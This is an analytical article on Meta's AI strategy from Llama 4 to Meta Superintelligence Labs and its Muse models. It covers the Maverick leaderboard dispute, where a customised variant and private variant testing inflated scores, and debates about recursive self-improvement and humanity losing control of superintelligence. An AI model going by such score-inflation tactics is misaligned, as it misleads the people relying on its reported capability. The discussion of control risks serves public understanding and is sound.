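LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. LMArena assumes that each model *i* has a strength πᵢ and beats model *j* with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). It estimates the strengths that best fit the votes and converts them into scores. A model with a 400-point lead over another has 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote between them.

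In its launch announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Meta gave Maverick a score of 1417, which put it in second place, but credited the score to an "experimental chat version". People could not download that version. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The downloadable version ranked below GPT-4o and other older models, and one user found it in 32nd place (TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*).

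Meta said in its defence that it experimented with many variants and that this one was "chat optimized" (AiNews). Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Even so, readers who saw the score next to the name Maverick could easily have assumed that they were getting the model that had earned it.

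Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. Companies could test many variants in private and publish only the best score. The researchers analysed 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 to identify models that companies were testing anonymously. Meta had tested 27 before launching Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested 10.

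This inflates scores even when the variants are equally good. Every score contains some luck, because it depends on which visitors vote and what they ask, and the highest of 27 scores will usually be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069. A 17-point lead implies winning only about 52% of contests, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

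They also trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data. On a set of LMArena questions, the copy trained without LMArena data won 23.5% of its contests against a small Llama model. The copy trained on 70% LMArena data won 49.9%, but it did no better on a general knowledge test. A company can therefore improve its ranking without making its model more capable overall.

Most of the study's authors worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. They had no access to the scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not measure how much Meta had gained. Their simulations are also hard to use because the paper gives the benefit both as about 100 points from 10 variants and as about 50 points from 20.

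LMArena replied that it had helped many companies besides Meta test models before release, and that it only published scores for models that companies released publicly. Willison objected that this did not answer the main criticism, since a company could still enter dozens of models and choose the winner. LMArena had also made an exception to its policy by publishing a score for Experimental Maverick, which Meta had not released publicly.

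LeCun gave the most damaging account in an interview with the Financial Times as he was leaving Meta. He said the results "were fudged a little bit", with the team using different models for different tests. This does not contradict Al-Dahle, who had denied only that the team trained on the test questions. LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he did not run the GenAI group and had long doubted that large language models would lead to human-level AI. But he was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, and the Maverick episode fits his description.

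### The end of the GenAI group

Meta postponed Behemoth in May 2025 because of disappointing internal results, according to TBPN Digest (2025), and has not released it. The same month, Cox split the GenAI group in two. Connor Hayes took charge of AI products, while Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel led AGI Foundations, the unit responsible for Llama. FAIR stayed separate. Cox wanted each team to have more ownership of its work and to depend less on the others, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025).

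That month, Zuckerberg announced that Meta AI had a billion monthly users. Meta had put the assistant inside apps that billions of people already used, so the figure was better evidence of its reach than of the quality of its models. Zuckerberg was unhappy with the models. LeCun said that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" in the Llama 4 results and sidelined the whole GenAI organisation (The Decoder). Within weeks of Cox's reorganisation, Zuckerberg was recruiting outsiders to lead a new organisation.

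## Meta Superintelligence Labs and Zuckerberg's role today

Zuckerberg began by asking Alexandr Wang for advice. Wang, then 28, had dropped out of MIT and co-founded Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models. In April 2025, shortly after Meta released Llama 4, the two talked by phone for about 44 minutes. Two days later Wang sent a long memo about what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. He advised hiring a few exceptional people and being willing to start from scratch, according to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026).

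Zuckerberg could have given the Llama team another chance, which would have been the cheapest option, but he had lost confidence in it. He reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, but Sutskever turned him down. Meta could also have paid to use a competitor's models. Zuckerberg has since argued that Meta's products need models with an unusual mix of abilities, such as understanding video, so Meta should train its own.

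In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, valuing the company at about $29 billion, and Wang joined Meta. Google and OpenAI, both Scale customers, reportedly cut back their work with it after the deal. That probably made the stake less valuable, so most of the price is best seen as the cost of hiring Wang and his colleagues.

Zuckerberg did much of the other recruiting himself. Bloomberg reported that he invited researchers to his homes and rearranged desks at headquarters so that the new team would sit near him. Some offers were rumoured to be worth $100 million. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years, then accepted roughly $250 million after meeting Zuckerberg. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the recruiting felt as if someone were "breaking into our home".

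These sums look less strange next to Meta's spending on hardware. Deitke's reported pay comes to $62.5 million a year, less than 0.1% of Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 (its spending on long-lived assets, mainly data centres and chips). A researcher who got 1% more out of that hardware would be worth far more than Deitke is paid. Despite the high pay, at least two recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks, according to Wired.

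On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in a memo to staff. He wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and named 11 researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer, and Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, took charge of AI products and applied research. Goldman (2025) warned in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org* that Meta's many AI scientists might not welcome a leader who was not a computer scientist.

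### Four units and one departure

In August 2025 Wang divided MSL into four units:

- TBD Lab, a small team under Wang himself, trains the largest models.
- FAIR does longer-term research.
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, turns the models into things people use.
- MSL Infra runs the computing systems that the researchers need.

That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from MSL, including research jobs at FAIR, but spared TBD Lab. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. He had given Zuckerberg the same advice in April.

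LeCun left around the end of the year to start a company that develops world models, AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He had long been sceptical of large language models, which MSL was betting on. He had also ended up reporting to Wang, and he told the Financial Times that Wang had no research experience. FAIR still exists, but Zuckerberg no longer relies on the approach he took in 2013, when he hired a famous scientist and let the lab choose its own problems.

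### What the bet has cost

In late 2025 Zuckerberg had to decide how much to spend on AI before Wang's team had finished a model. In the Cheeky Pint interview *Muse Wonder* (2026), he recalled considering spending $100 billion or $200 billion: "We haven't seen the models yet." Susan Li, the chief financial officer, took Wang aside several times at an executive gathering in Hawaii and, by his account, warned him that "if this doesn't work, this is going to be really, really bad".

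Meta's capital expenditure was $72.2 billion in 2025, and the company now expects to spend nearly twice as much in 2026, between $135 billion and $145 billion. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, Meta has raised the low end of that range at every quarterly report since January, when the low end was $115 billion.

The spending now exceeds what the business brings in. Free cash flow is the cash left over from operations after capital expenditure, and it turned negative in the third quarter of 2026. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, gave these figures:

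| | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $19.4 billion | $31.0 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | $0.8 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Operating profit fell 37% from a year earlier to $13.0 billion, mostly because Meta settled claims about young people's safety with a group of state attorneys general. Without the settlement charge, profit would have been $22.9 billion, up about 12%, while revenue grew 26%, so Meta's other costs were also rising faster than revenue.

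Investors had reacted badly to earlier increases in the spending forecast, but this time the shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading. "Our investments are paying off," Zuckerberg said in the results published on 21 October (Meta, 2026). That is probably true of the AI that chooses ads and posts, since advertising brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue. The results are weak evidence about MSL, whose first models had been out for only a few months.

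Rijo (2026) argued in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* that Meta would need that much outside money, possibly as early as the autumn of 2026. The non-voting shares that Meta announced in October would let it raise the money without weakening Zuckerberg's control. Even without them, Meta could have raised about $700 billion from ordinary shares before he lost his voting majority, according to a filing described by Gerut (2026) in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*. His Class B shares carry about 3.4 billion votes and other holders have about 2.2 billion, which leaves room for roughly 1.2 billion new one-vote shares.

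The AI budget alone therefore doesn't explain why Meta needed the new class of non-voting shares. Zuckerberg could also sell these shares to pay a proposed wealth tax in California. Some shareholders have sued to block the plan, alleging that he "has always been fixated with his control" (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*).

### The Muse models

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Muse, a personal agent, followed in the United States on 8 September. It can work across a user's apps, use personal information and continue tasks in the background. It quickly became the most popular free app on Apple's App Store, with more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. Its audience is still much smaller than that of Meta AI, the older assistant inside Meta's apps, which had a billion monthly users in 2025.

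On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents them as state-of-the-art on personal and professional tasks that take an agent many steps. Both have features for tracking what matters to the user and staying on a long task. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder Meta's first frontier model, meaning one that competes with the most capable models available.

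Both descriptions are Meta's own, and the dispute over Llama 4's leaderboard score is good reason to be cautious about how Meta ranks its own models.

Zuckerberg's new lab has given Meta a popular product and a steady run of models, which the GenAI group had struggled to deliver. But even by Meta's account, the lab didn't produce a frontier model until October 2026, and reaching the frontier falls short of the lead he wanted in his 2025 memo.

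### From open to mixed release

A year after arguing that open release was the way forward for AI, Zuckerberg became more cautious. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". MSL now decides model by model:

| Model | Released | Terms |
|---|---|---|
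| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed at launch |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open weights, with few restrictions |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed; developers can pay to use it |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Closed; only for subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's coding tool |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open weights, with limits on commercial use |

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a computer with one consumer graphics card. Davison reported in *Meta launches open AI model* (2026) that Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. The whole model fits across two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

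Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it was releasing the weights, and judged that the model met the thresholds in the company's risk framework. But outsiders can remove that training, as they did with Llama 2, so the release is safe only if the model would do little harm without it.

Zuckerberg's policy now looks much as sceptics of his 2024 letter expected. Meta sells access to its best models and gives away smaller ones, or older ones once it has something better. This order can also be defended on safety grounds, because Meta can watch how people misuse a closed model before making an open release, which it can't reverse. Commercial and safety motives lead to the same decisions for now, so it is hard to tell how much each matters.

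When Meta released Glimmer, Zuckerberg also asked for changes in US policy. Chinese companies led in open-weight models, and he argued that American labs faced more restrictions on training data. He did not think restricting access to foreign models would solve the problem. He promised Meta's independent directors would get the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

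### The essay of August 2026

Zuckerberg set out his wider case the same day in a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that prosperity comes from empowering individuals, that people should use superintelligence mainly to invent things, and that safety depends on a balance of power. He considered the most important question to be who would have access to superintelligence and what they would use it for.

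Zuckerberg reasoned that each person should direct their own superintelligence, because people disagree about what makes a good life and no expert or machine can settle the question for them. He added that major advances have often come from outsiders, such as the Wright brothers, so spreading powerful tools widely should produce more inventions. He expected this to create more jobs over time, because people could start businesses without raising money or building large teams.

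Zuckerberg wants everyone to have an agent that knows their goals and works for them around the clock, with privacy protections similar to WhatsApp's encryption. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people. People who wanted more computing power would bid for it in an auction, which he said would keep prices as low as possible and direct it to whatever people valued most.

Zuckerberg was surprised that so many AI developers talked about doom, and did not see why anyone who expected AI to make humanity irrelevant would rush to build it. He also objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. He wrote that hoping an absolute power would be benevolent had not worked well in the past.

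Zuckerberg is right that a small group with sole control of superintelligence would be dangerous, even if its members meant well. But his remedy of wide access depends on defence keeping up with attack. If one person's agent can help make a weapon faster than everyone else's agents can protect against it, wider access makes people less safe. Wide access also does nothing by itself to keep an AI system under its user's control.

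Meta, which Zuckerberg controls, would also hold a lot of power in this future, because it would own the data centres, set the terms of the free service and run the auction. An auction also measures what people value by what they can pay, so a rich person pursuing a hobby could outbid a poor person with a medical question.

### The dispute over a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a three-step plan for AI safety that included a proposal for companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon expressed support. Altman also promised to match a commitment to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

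Amodei was concerned that models were advancing faster than the measures meant to keep them safe. If he was right, there is a strong case for coordination, because a lab that slows down alone may achieve little. Suppose two labs both believe that six more months of safety work would make a disaster much less likely. If only one pauses, it loses customers and researchers, and the other lab's system is still just as dangerous. Each lab is better off continuing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that everyone paused. An agreement could solve this problem if outside evaluators could check that both labs were keeping to it.

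Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve other AI systems and each generation speeds up the next, makes early action more urgent. People would have less time to study each new model while mistakes became harder to reverse. Waiting for clear evidence of harm could then mean acting too late, as Musk argued in 2017.

Zuckerberg disagreed a few days later in a post on X. He argued that every lab already had a duty to go no faster than safety allowed, and also had a reason to, partly because it would face "significant liability" for harm. He said Meta had delayed the Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure, and had not asked others to do so first. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) noted that he did not name Anthropic.

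The Muse delay shows that a company can hold back a product voluntarily, but Meta had its own reasons to make an agent secure before people trusted it with their personal information. Slowing research on more capable models is a harder test, since the lab would bear the losses while everyone shared the benefit. Liability only partly fixes this. A court can make Meta pay for a data leak, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and there might be no court to order payment if humans lost control of AI.

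A better argument for Zuckerberg's position is that governments might be unable to verify a slowdown, especially in China, and a lab that cheated could then take the lead. Another is that an agreement among the leading companies could protect them from competitors. Meta has an interest in opposing a slowdown, because it was still trying to catch up and a slowdown might have kept it behind. Anthropic has the opposite interest, so neither company's position is good evidence of who is right.

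Zuckerberg wrote that labs should use a large majority of their computing power to serve people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement". Neither he nor Wang described this as a ban on recursive self-improvement at Meta. Such a split would also restrict research less as total computing power grows. Meta's AI infrastructure is passing five gigawatts, so even if 80% of it served users, a gigawatt would be left for research.

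### Wang's warning

On 22 November 2026 Wang posted on X that "superintelligence is arriving". He was responding to the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, who reported that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Wang wrote that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of either "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people in every field.

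Wang also criticised industry colleagues who treated superintelligence as inevitable and thought the only problem was how to build it safely. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. The post had more than 8 million views within half a day. Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for President Obama, called it madness and wanted elected officials to stop the leading labs. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026).

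Critics asked, in effect, why Wang was building something he thought people might not be able to control. He replied that the path was not inevitable and that leaders' choices mattered. He said Meta was investing more in safety every day, and cited the Muse delay and Zuckerberg's proposal on computing power, which he said applied to Meta too.

This answers only part of the criticism. Moving computing power from self-improvement to customers might delay superintelligence if Meta and its competitors did it, but Meta has not published a way for outsiders to check how it divides its computing power. Wang's second worry was about superintelligence itself, however slowly it arrives, and his lab's stated purpose is to build it. His post also fits poorly with the August essay, in which Zuckerberg complained about talk of doom from people developing AI.

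### What Zuckerberg does now

Zuckerberg works with MSL day to day and tests its products himself. He had early prototypes of Muse coach him in martial arts through gym cameras, and pushed for it to work faster because he had only a minute between rounds. He joked that this had become his own evaluation of the product.

He also has the final say on AI spending and on which models Meta releases. He promised the independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria, which would limit his control over releases, but they would not necessarily approve each release, and he has enough votes to replace them. In October Meta reported that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds in the company's framework, but it did not say whether the directors had approved those thresholds.

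Zuckerberg sits on the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He attended a White House meeting on AI on 29 September 2026, two weeks after he rejected a coordinated slowdown. He can therefore advise the government on AI policy while asking it to ease the rules on the data Meta uses to train its models.
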